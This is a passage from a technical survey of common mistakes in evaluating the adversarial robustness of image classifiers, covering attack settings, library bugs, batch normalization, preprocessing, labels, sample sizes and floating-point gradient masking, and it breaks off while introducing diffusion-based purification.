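The short test did not predict this. The share of images that survived 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006). A better predictor was how much further the ten-step attack got than a single step, relative to the progress the gradient predicted for a single step. Its correlation with the later loss was 0.811. This extra progress closely tracked how much the attack gained by turning away from its first direction, which fits the idea that fragile networks are those where the attack has to change direction.

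Short attacks remain common because they take much less computing time. Going from 10 to 200 steps raised the time for the 42 networks from about 2 GPU-hours to 41. Choosing attacks carefully can save some of that time. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest successful change and fixed in advance how many passes through the model each could use. Under the ℓ2 norm, a combination with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

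### The same attack in different libraries

Most testers download their attacks, so they inherit the library programmers' decisions. For *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and the attacks' inventors. They ran them on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). Each implementation could use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and kept the best image found, which removed the last-step error from the comparison.

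To score an attack, they drew a curve of the model's accuracy under that attack as the budget grows from zero. They drew a second curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. With clean accuracy ρ, and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which this second curve reaches zero, the score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where A is the area under the attack's own curve and A* the area under the best one. If ρ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, A* is 0.03 and A is 0.045, the score is 0.045/0.06, or 75%. They call this figure optimality and average it over the networks.

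APGD, AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm with its inventors' code but 26% with the ART library's. ART's score was low because its changes to the images were much larger than necessary, not because the attack rarely succeeded. It still fooled the models on 98.8% of images when the size of the change didn't matter.

Cinà and colleagues read the code and traced the gap mainly to the number of restarts: ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original runs it once. APGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark has to run it repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest one that works. With five restarts each time, the 2,000 passes run out before the search reaches the small budgets. Without a cap on passes, extra restarts would make the attack stronger.

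The restarts may not explain the whole loss. Under the usual limit on each pixel, ART's version scored 77.5% against 97.5%, a much smaller loss. The projection might explain the rest, since the original ℓ1 attack uses the exact method from *Mind the box*, but confirming that would take a line-by-line comparison.

On ImageNet under the ℓ2 norm, the APGD attack scored 95.9% in the AdvLib library but 36.2% in the APGD inventors' own code. The two implementations use different loss functions by default, so always using the original code isn't a safe rule.

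The outright coding errors that Cinà and colleagues list are mostly crashes. One attack stops if any image is still classified correctly after its first stage, and two others run into indexing errors. Because a crash won't be mistaken for robustness, their benchmark is much better evidence about default settings than about silent bugs.

DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defenses, gives clearer evidence of silent bugs. Its programmers rewrote the attacks themselves, and they reported that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 had a 30.4% success rate on the platform's MNIST model. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) ran a separate implementation of FGSM on the same model with the same budget and got 66%. FGSM has one step and no restarts, so few settings could explain the gap. All four attacks that Carlini examined had at least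 one significant flaw, although correct public versions of each existed.

### Attacks that look too strong

Some of these errors can also make an attack too strong, so that a sound defense appears broken. For example, a programmer may convert the budget to 0.127 for normalized inputs even though the model normalizes internally and the attack runs on raw pixels. The attacker then has a budget of about 32/255 instead of 8/255. Clipping to the wrong range after the projection can also make the perturbation exceed the budget.

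*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) describes how earlier Wasserstein attacks clipped pixels to the valid range as their last step, which can push an image over the perturbation budget. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move across an image, and how far, to turn one picture into another. Clipping last is safe under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms because it never moves a pixel further from its original value, but it can increase the Wasserstein distance. This caused little trouble in the earlier attacks because they were weak, and their images often used less than half of the budget. When the paper's stronger attacks used the full budget, the same clipping left images over it by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%.

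Keeping the best step can also inflate an attack's success if the defense is random. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that ME-Net, a defense that hides random pixels and reconstructs them, sometimes misclassified an image because of an unlucky choice of pixels. If such a defense errs on an unmodified image 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if the attack does nothing useful. The tester has to run the saved image through the defense again, preferably many times, before counting it as a success.

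Anyone who claims to have broken a defense should therefore measure the change to each finished image on the original pixel scale, after all clipping. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does part of this by listing the average change actually applied to its 1,000 test images beside each nominal budget. For a claimed break, the largest change is more useful, because the average can be within the limit even when a few images far exceed it.

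## What goes wrong when the wrong model, inputs or subset is measured?

An attack with the right budget, enough steps and the right output still gives a wrong result if the program runs it on something other than the defended model. This can easily happen by accident in networks that use batch normalization, a type of layer common in image classifiers.

### A model that changes during the attack

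A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales each feature (an intermediate value inside the network) so that its average is near 0 and its spread near 1. During training, the layer computes the average and spread from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. It also updates a running average of each. For the mean, the update is

$$\hat\mu \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\hat\mu + \tau\,\mu_B,$$

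where $\mu_B$ is the mean of the current batch and τ is a small number, often 0.1. After training, the programmer is supposed to freeze the running averages, and the layer then uses them for every image. Most libraries have a single switch for this, which is easy to forget.

If a batch normalization layer isn't frozen during evaluation, the network's output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Suppose a feature has the values 2 and 4 for two images, and the frozen mean and spread are 3 and 1. The layer outputs −1 and 1. If an attack raises the feature by 1 in both images, a frozen layer outputs 0 and 2. An unfrozen layer computes a new mean of 4 and outputs −1 and 1 again, so the change doesn't reach the rest of the network.

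The stored averages also change during the attack. With τ = 0.1, the 20 passes of a 20-step attack move the stored mean about 88% of the way (1 − 0.9²⁰) from its value on clean images to its value on attacked ones, if the value on attacked images stays roughly constant. Each gradient then comes from a slightly different model, and the final count may use yet another.

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) switched the batch normalization layers of trained networks from stored averages to those of the current batch, without retraining the networks. For one CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.02, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The gain varied a lot between networks, and VGG16 gained only about 4 points. The researchers treat the result as evidence that the stored averages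 make networks vulnerable. But every image in the batch was attacked, so the layers could remove the shift the images shared. A single adversarial image in a batch of ordinary ones would barely move the batch's average, so most of the protection should disappear in that case.

The mistake is hard to detect from clean accuracy. According to *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), the batch averages usually converge to the running averages by the end of ordinary training, so the network behaves about the same with either.

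A mistake of this kind affected the evaluation of the defense in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021). They used a pre-trained network to guide the training of a second network, so that the pixels to which its answer is most sensitive lie on the object in the picture. Training needs no adversarial examples, so it takes much less computation than the usual approach. On CIFAR-10 they reported 90.63% clean accuracy, 59.59% under 20 steps of PGD and 54.71% under AutoAttack, better than every method they compared it with.

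Zimmermann and colleagues became suspicious when the original attack failed their test with planted adversarial examples. They read the code and found that it did not freeze the batch normalization statistics. After they froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% (their figure) to 1% or less. They report only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the extra steps.

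The AutoAttack figure is harder to explain by a weak attack. AutoAttack does not depend on the tester's settings, so it should have pushed accuracy far below 54.71% on a model this weak. It probably ran on the unfrozen model too, in which case a good standard attack gave a wrong figure because of the model's state. Another reason for caution was in the results table, where JARN-AT1, an earlier defense that also shapes the network's sensitivity to resemble the image, scored 50.0% against five steps of PGD, 15.5% against 20 steps and 0.26% against AutoAttack.

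Some defenses deliberately change the model or the input at test time. An attack on them has to account for these changes, because freezing the model and input would test a different defense. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a range of these defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They found that none was significantly better than a fixed defense and that some weakened the underlying model.

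A tester can check for accidental changes to the model by classifying an image alone and then in a batch. A frozen model gives the same scores both times, apart from tiny rounding differences.

### Inputs that differ between the attack and the count

Before an image reaches the network, a program reads it from a file, resizes it, perhaps crops it, and rescales its values. If the attack code and the scoring code do this differently, the network receives a different image during scoring from the one the attack built. Clean accuracy may still look normal because both versions can work well on ordinary photographs. An adversarial perturbation is much more delicate, and a small shift can stop it from fooling the network.

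SHIELD, a 2018 defense for ImageNet classifiers, recompresses each image as a JPEG, with a randomly chosen quality for each small block, and lets four networks vote on the result. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), Cornelius, Das and four colleagues re-examined the defense, which five of the six had also worked on. Cornelius noticed that adversarial images fooled a second implementation with the same settings but not the released code. The released code cropped each image to its center during testing, a step that is useful in training but customarily turned off for tests. The attacks in the original evaluation had ignored the crop. Once Cornelius disabled it, the images fooled the released code as well.

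Suppose the crop keeps the central 87.5% of the width and height, a common setting. An image 224 pixels wide loses 14 pixels on each side, and the program stretches the remaining 196 back to 224. A change the attack made at column 50 reaches the network at about column 41. The crop also removes about 23% of the image's area, along with any changes the attack made there. An attacker who knows about the crop can easily account for it, because cropping and resizing are differentiable.

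Cornelius and colleagues say that the crop contributed "significantly" to the published robustness, but they give no separate figure. Their main result is that SHIELD without the crop classified only 17 of 1,000 images correctly under an attack designed for the full defense, with a budget of 16/255, compared with 633 without an attack. The 2018 evaluation reported a loss of only 16.3% in accuracy, but it assumed an attacker who did not know about the compression. When Cornelius and colleagues tested that kind of attacker, using PGD and no crop, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 38.1%, or about 25 points. The larger loss may be due to the missing crop, the change of attack, or both.

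A mismatch can also make models look less robust than they are. This happened in tests of transfer attacks, which use images built on one model to attack another, the victim. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier studies often fed the images straight to the victim or only resized them, although victims in real use typically also crop. Restoring each victim's normal processing raised average accuracy on the same images from 86.16% to 87.79%. The increase is small, but the attack was weak and left most answers correct even without that processing.

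Even when every defense has the right preprocessing, the results may not be strictly comparable. Croce and colleagues allow different image sizes and crops in their ImageNet ranking and treat them as design choices, like network architecture. They apply the same budget of 4/255 to every model, but an attacker can change about three times as many values in a 384 by 384 pixel image as in a 224 by 224 one.

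Saving the attacked images to files can change them too. An attack works with fractional pixel values, while ordinary image files store whole brightness steps from 0 to 255. If the budget is 0.03, or 7.65 steps, the attack can raise a pixel from 100 to 107.65. Rounding to the nearest step saves it as 108, slightly over the budget. Dropping the fraction, as a plain conversion to whole numbers does, saves it as 107, which weakens the attack. With a budget of 8/255, the limit is exactly 108, but the computer may hold the value as 107.99999, so dropping the fraction still gives 107.

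Rounding pixel values can completely undo attacks that look for the smallest successful change. If an attack needs to move each pixel by at most 0.4 of a step, rounding restores the original image exactly. The model is then safe against attackers who must submit ordinary image files, but not against those who can feed it unrounded values directly. Testers should decide in advance which of these attackers they are testing against and score the images in the form that attacker would submit.

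### Attacking the wrong label

PGD raises the loss for whatever label it is given, which should be the true label in a robustness test. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, tested a defense that combines the votes of one ordinary network and two networks that store their numbers in only two or four bits. They reported 72.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.55% under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1.

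Zimmermann and colleagues found that the attack code was sound, but the evaluation gave it the ensemble's own prediction instead of the true label. On images that the ensemble classifies correctly, the two are identical and the attack works as intended. On the others, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong answer, sometimes to the right one. The mistake is easy to make with CleverHans, the library Sen and colleagues used, because several of its attacks use the model's prediction when the caller supplies no label.

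Before any attack, the ensemble would get about 726 of 1,000 test images right and 274 wrong. A correct evaluation counts all 274 as errors, whatever the attack does to them. To see what the bug adds, suppose a strong attack leaves 15 of the 726 correct. This matches the 1.5% accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues measured for EMPIR, using 100 steps and a budget of only 0.031.

| Share of the 274 errors that the attack corrects | Images correct after the attack | Robust accuracy reported |
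|---|---|---|
| None (true labels) | 15 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 9 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 44% | 136 | 13.6% |

The middle row assumes that each misclassified image moves to one of the other nine classes at random. The last row reproduces the published figure. A share of 44% is possible, since the right class is often a network's second choice, but the bug may not account for the whole gap, because Tramèr and colleagues also ran more steps and used a different loss, which averaged the three networks' probabilities. Zimmermann and colleagues say only that switching to the true label reduced robust accuracy "drastically".

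Whatever the cause, the reported robust accuracy of 13.55% at 0.1 was far too high. A larger perturbation budget can only help the attacker, so robust accuracy at 0.1 cannot exceed the 1.5% at 0.031. At least 120 of the 136 images counted as correct were either misclassified before the attack or should have been misclassified after it.

Sabre's accuracy rose under attack, which revealed that its test was faulty, but EMPIR's totals look normal, with 72.56% accuracy before the attack and 13.55% under it. The error shows up only in individual images that the model misclassifies before the attack and classifies correctly afterward. Partly for this reason, the checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends comparing attacks image by image instead of by dataset averages. The simplest remedy is to attack only the images that the model classifies correctly and count the rest as errors.

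In the published EMPIR results, the ensemble scored 20.45% on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, a one-step attack, and 24.59% against BIM, which takes 40 smaller steps within the same budget. BIM's weaker result is another sign of trouble, because the same checklist includes verifying that attacks with many steps do better than attacks with one.

### Averaging over attacks

Sen and colleagues summarized their results by average accuracy under four attacks. On CIFAR-10, EMPIR averaged 26.78% and an ordinary network 11.58%, a gain of 15.2 points. But an attacker will use whichever attack works best. Under the most damaging of the four, EMPIR scored 13.55% and the ordinary network 10.28%, so the gain shrinks to about 3 points, even before correcting the labels.

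The lowest accuracy measured under any single attack may still be too high, because different attacks can succeed on different images. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 images and another succeeds on 30 others. Each leaves 70% accuracy on its own, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 40%. A tester should therefore count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Ling and colleagues used their platform DEEPSEC, which had the weak version of FGSM, to rank defenses by their average accuracy over many attacks, including attacks with different kinds of budget. Carlini points out that 60% robustness by this measure means that an attacker who picks a type of budget at random, then a random attack of that type, fails 60% of the time. The top-ranked defense on CIFAR-10 was a simple form of adversarial training that earlier work had found to be weaker than the PGD-based training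 of Mądry and colleagues.

DEEPSEC's comparison also used a poor copy of PGD-based training, which can make a sound defense look weak. Its version used a smaller network than the method calls for, mixed unmodified images into the training, and ran for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 83.

### Replayed attacks and missing images

DEEPSEC generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested each defended model on them. The paper called this setting "non-adaptive and white-box", but the test measures only how well adversarial examples transfer, which Carlini grants may be of some interest. An early draft of his critique gives the analogy of a processor that stores bytes in an unusual order. Existing malware would not run on it, but it would be no more secure, because attackers could rewrite their programs.

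Replaying the attacks also distorted their success rates. The platform tested a defended model only on images that had already fooled the undefended one, and the number of these images varied by attack. LLC is a one-step attack that pushes an image toward the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC does the same in many steps. On CIFAR-10, LLC fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC fooled it on all 1,000. Against the model with PGD-based training, the replayed LLC images succeeded 39% of the time and the ILLC images 16.3%. LLC therefore appeared more than twice as strong, although its rate came from only 134 images.

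Counting images reverses the order:

| Attack | Images replayed | Success rate reported | Images that fooled the defended model | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 39% | 52 | 5.2% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 | 16.3% |

The 5.2% is a minimum, because nobody reported whether any of the other 866 LLC images would fool the defended model. The true figure is probably not much higher, since images that failed to fool the undefended model are unlikely to fool one trained to resist attack.

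DEEPSEC's code also had separate bugs. A GitHub issue concerns its version of JSMA, an attack that changes a small share of an image's pixels, here 10%. The paper reports a 76% success rate and a rerun of DEEPSEC's code gave 72.3%, but the CleverHans version of the attack reached 95% on the same network. Although DEEPSEC's code was based on CleverHans, the two programs produced substantially different adversarial examples from an all-black image.

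### Errors from small samples

Strong attacks take a lot of computing time, so many evaluations use only 100 or 1,000 test images. If a model's robust accuracy under a given attack is p, and the tester draws n images at random, the measured figure has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If the true value is 50% and the sample size is 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually be between about 40% and 60%.

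| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

These margins are too small to explain the failures described so far. A fall from 60% to 1% is far outside them even with 100 images. They matter more for claims that one defense beats another by 2 or 3 points, because 1,000 images are too few to confirm a difference that small if each defense has its own random sample. Testing both defenses on the same images narrows the margin, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If one model alone is right on 35 of 1,000 images and the other alone on 25, the difference is 1 point, with a margin of about 1.5 points. With separate samples and 50% accuracy, the margin would be 4.4 points.

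A measured robust accuracy of zero also has a margin of error. If an attack succeeds on all 100 images tested, the model's true robust accuracy could still be 3%, since the attack would succeed on all 100 images about 5% of the time at that level. With 1,000 images, the same calculation gives about 0.3%.

The formula accounts only for the choice of images, but other things can vary between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If each run used 1,000 images, as in the platform's comparison of defenses, random sampling would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else must have changed between runs. The DEEPSEC paper gave no error bars, and with this much variation many of the differences between its attacks would not be statistically significant. Carlini's separate implementation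 reached 66%, almost five standard deviations above the average, so run-to-run variation does not explain the difference.

The formula also assumes a random sample, and the first images in a dataset may not be one. The first 5,000 images of the MNIST test set are easier to read than the last 5,000, so testing on the first 1,000 tends to overstate any model's accuracy. For the ImageNet ranking, Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random and published the image identifiers so that every defense is tested on the same images.

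## How do numerical errors and faulty gradients hide adversarial examples?

An attack can use the right model, images and labels and still fail because the computed gradient is wrong. In Sabre, a rounding function caused this. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic also rounds, and when a model's logits are large enough, it can round the whole gradient to zero. Programmers can introduce other gradient errors in more complicated defenses, such as by recomputing a step with slightly different numbers.

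### How 32-bit arithmetic loses the gradient

Most classifiers end with softmax, which turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where y is the true class. Substituting the formula for $p_y$ gives

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, so

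$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - [i = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise (the "one-hot" label). If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 and the first class is the true one, the gradient is −0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. On paper the entries always add up to zero.

If a two-class model's true-class logit is higher by a gap Δ, the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-\Delta}$, so the gradient is about $-e^{-\Delta}$ for the true class and $+e^{-\Delta}$ for the wrong one.

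The computer calculates the true-class entry by working out $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$ and then subtracting 1. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, and $1 + e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-\Delta}$ is at most $2^{-24}$. This happens when the gap $\Delta$ reaches 24 ln 2, or about 17, and the subtraction then gives exactly 0.

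The entry for the wrong class stays nonzero at larger gaps, because 32-bit floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near zero than near 1. The smallest positive one is $2^{-149}$, and anything below half of that rounds to zero, so the entry becomes zero at a gap of 150 ln 2, or about 104.

When the gap is between 17 and 104, the gradient is not zero but can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true-class logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong one at a rate of 1. The correct gradient for the pixel is

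$$-3e^{-\Delta} + e^{-\Delta} = -2e^{-\Delta},$$

so PGD should darken it. With the true-class entry rounded to zero, only $+e^{-\Delta}$ remains, and PGD, which ignores its size, brightens the pixel instead. A check for all-zero gradients, such as the one that Pintor and colleagues propose, would raise an alarm at a gap of 150 but not at a gap of 50.

The same calculation gives the limits for other number formats:

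| Format | Gap at which the true-class entry becomes 0 | Gap at which the other entries become 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 |

Programmers often use 16-bit arithmetic to save memory, and at that precision the problem can affect ordinary models. A gap of 8 between the logits of two classes corresponds to a confidence of 99.97%.

### Defensive distillation

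Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, in which the defender trains one network, then uses its output probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same size. The defender trains both networks with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a "temperature" T, for example 100, and sets T back to 1 when using the second network.

During training, the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to reach the same probabilities. At test time, the logits are no longer divided, but they are still large. A gap of 5 after the division, which gives a confidence of about 94% if the nine other classes have equal logits, becomes a gap of 500, far beyond the limit of 104.

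Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distillation increases the size of the logits. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. An existing attack, which changes a small number of pixels to make the network predict a chosen wrong class, succeeded on 0.45% of MNIST images against the distilled network. After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T inside the attack and made two smaller changes, it succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. They warn that the comparison is not quite fair, since they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but the results show no evidence that distillation protected the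 network.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids softmax altogether. To push an image toward a target class t, the attack minimizes the margin

$$\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,$$

which becomes negative once the model outputs t. The derivative is +1 for the highest competing logit and −1 for the target, however large the gap between them, so there is nothing to round away. The new attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

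The temperature experiment in the same paper is good evidence that distillation had only disabled the old attacks. In the original evaluation, the attack success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example had almost no correlation with T (−0.05). Distillation did make a small difference on CIFAR-10, where it raised the average ℓ2 change the attack needed from 0.33 to 0.60.

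Rounding doesn't account for every failed attack on distilled networks, so switching to logits may not be enough to make an attack work. One version of the pixel attack uses logits instead of softmax outputs, yet it fails too. It gives equal weight to every change in a logit, so it may leave a pixel unchanged because altering it would raise the logit of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90, which has no effect on the predicted class. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant changes a hundredfold. FGSM, the one-step attack, also kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

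### A network built from saturated units

Like softmax, the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, flattens out. It squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and some networks apply it to every internal value. Nayebi and Ganguli's *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (March 2017) proposed training networks so that these values end up close to 0 or 1. The resulting networks resisted gradient attacks.

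Software usually computes the slope of the sigmoid from its output s, as s(1 − s). For an input of 20, the true slope is about 0.000000002, but in 32-bit arithmetic s rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0. Since the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers, a saturated layer can reduce the gradient to zero in all earlier layers and at the network's input.

The following month, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained a small three-layer network with the same method. More than 98% of its gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned them unchanged.

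To fix this, they made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. In a saturated network this hardly changes the outputs, but it makes the slopes large enough for the computer to represent. They then ran the resulting images through the original network.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
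| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

ReLU, which is more common than the sigmoid, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In ReLU networks, the final softmax saturated, and scaling down the last layer fixed this.

Nayebi and Ganguli had also tried 1,000 iterations of a slower attack, but that attack needs gradients too, and it cannot change the input when the gradient is zero. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would be fooled in the same way. They argued only that nobody had ruled out rounding as the source of the robustness.

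### Operations that cancel only on paper

Error Correcting Codes, a 2019 defense by Verma and Swami, replaces one ten-class classifier with many classifiers that each make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the image belongs to a particular half of the classes. Every class has its own pattern of correct predictions, and the defense chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the classifiers' predictions. An attacker should therefore have to change several predictions at once.

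Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. They cited this decline as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy at 0.5 should have been about 10% at most, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image gray.

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each classifier's output went through a sigmoid, the program took the logarithm of the result, softmax followed, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Much of this chain does nothing on paper. If $s_j$ is the score for class j, then

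$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log s)_j = \frac{e^{\log s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\log s_k}} = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k},$$

because the exponential inside softmax undoes the logarithm. The computer still performs both steps and differentiates them separately. Take just the logarithm of a sigmoid, with an input of −110. Its true slope is almost exactly 1. The program gets there by multiplying the slope of the logarithm, 1/s, by the slope of the sigmoid, s(1 − s). But s has rounded to zero, so the program multiplies infinity by zero, and the result is "not a number", which gives the attack no direction.

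Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy loss with a margin between logits. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. Because they changed the loss and removed those functions together, the experiment does not show how much of this drop came from numerical error alone. They then searched more thoroughly by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, starting five times from random points and counting the attack as successful if it succeeded at any step. This lowered accuracy by about another 15 points, to below 5%.

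### Losses that survive large logits

An attack has to work on models whose logits may be of any size, so several groups have designed losses that ignore the size. AutoAttack uses one called the difference of logits ratio (DLR) in part of its test:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image with logits of 10, 4 and 2, the loss is −6/8, or −0.75. If a defense multiplies all logits by 100, the loss is −600/800, which is again −0.75. The cross-entropy gradient of the first model is small but usable, while that of the second is zero.

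Yu and Xu proposed a different remedy in 2023, a loss called MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"). It keeps cross-entropy but first divides all logits by the gap between the top two:

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \quad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2},\ T = 1.$$

MIFPE divides the logits by Δ, the gap between the two largest, and treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Logits of 1,000, 400 and 200 become 1.67, 0.67 and 0.33, which give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16, so every entry of the gradient has an ordinary size. MIFPE uses all of the logits, unlike the margin and DLR losses.

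Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether T = 1 is the best choice. They divide the largest possible rounding error by the size of the gradient term that matters most, which is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{\pi_1}),$$

where t takes the place of T and $p_{\pi_1}$ is the top probability after rescaling. The relative error is smallest where this expression is largest, and the best t depends on the logits, so their new loss recalculates it at every step.

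With two classes, $1 - p_{\pi_1}$ equals $1/(1 + e^t)$, so $t(1 - p_{\pi_1})$ peaks at t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1 it reaches 97% of that peak, which may explain why the new loss gains so little over the old one. The comparison of the two losses used 100 steps of PGD and also listed results from the much longer AutoAttack test.

| CIFAR-10 defense | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | DLR | MIFPE | New loss | AutoAttack |
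|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| HYDRA | 88.98% | 59.53% | 58.30% | 57.39% | 57.36% | 57.14% |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.69% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The choice of loss changed the first defense's measured accuracy by 39 points, and a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have reported that the model was almost immune to attack. MIFPE lowered measured accuracy by 2 or 3 points on most of the other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, as it did for HYDRA.

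Yu and colleagues attribute those smaller gains to rounding errors too. This is less certain, because dividing the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class, which would alter the result even without rounding errors. Running the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit precision would separate the two effects. For MMA training, accuracy under every loss was at least 7 points higher than under AutoAttack, so something other than the loss was limiting the 100-step attack.

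Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defense that trains a network to place the features of each class near their own fixed point. The network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, much as in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. An attack that instead moved the network's internal features directly toward the fixed point of a wrong class lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

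### How diffusion-based purification works

Purification defenses try to clean an image before the classifier receives it. The ones that have lasted longest use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures a little at a time. To purify an image x, the defense first mixes it with noise ϵ:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

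where α is below 1 and shrinks as the chosen noise level t* rises. The model then removes the noise over many small steps and passes the result to the classifier. The noise is supposed to drown the attacker's small perturbation, and the model is supposed to rebuild a natural picture from what remains. The steps usually add fresh noise as well, so the same image comes out slightly different each time.

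DiffPure, the best-known version, takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10. Another version, GDMP, purifies each CIFAR-10 image four times, with 36 steps each time. It uses guidance, which means steering every step toward the original image to preserve its content.

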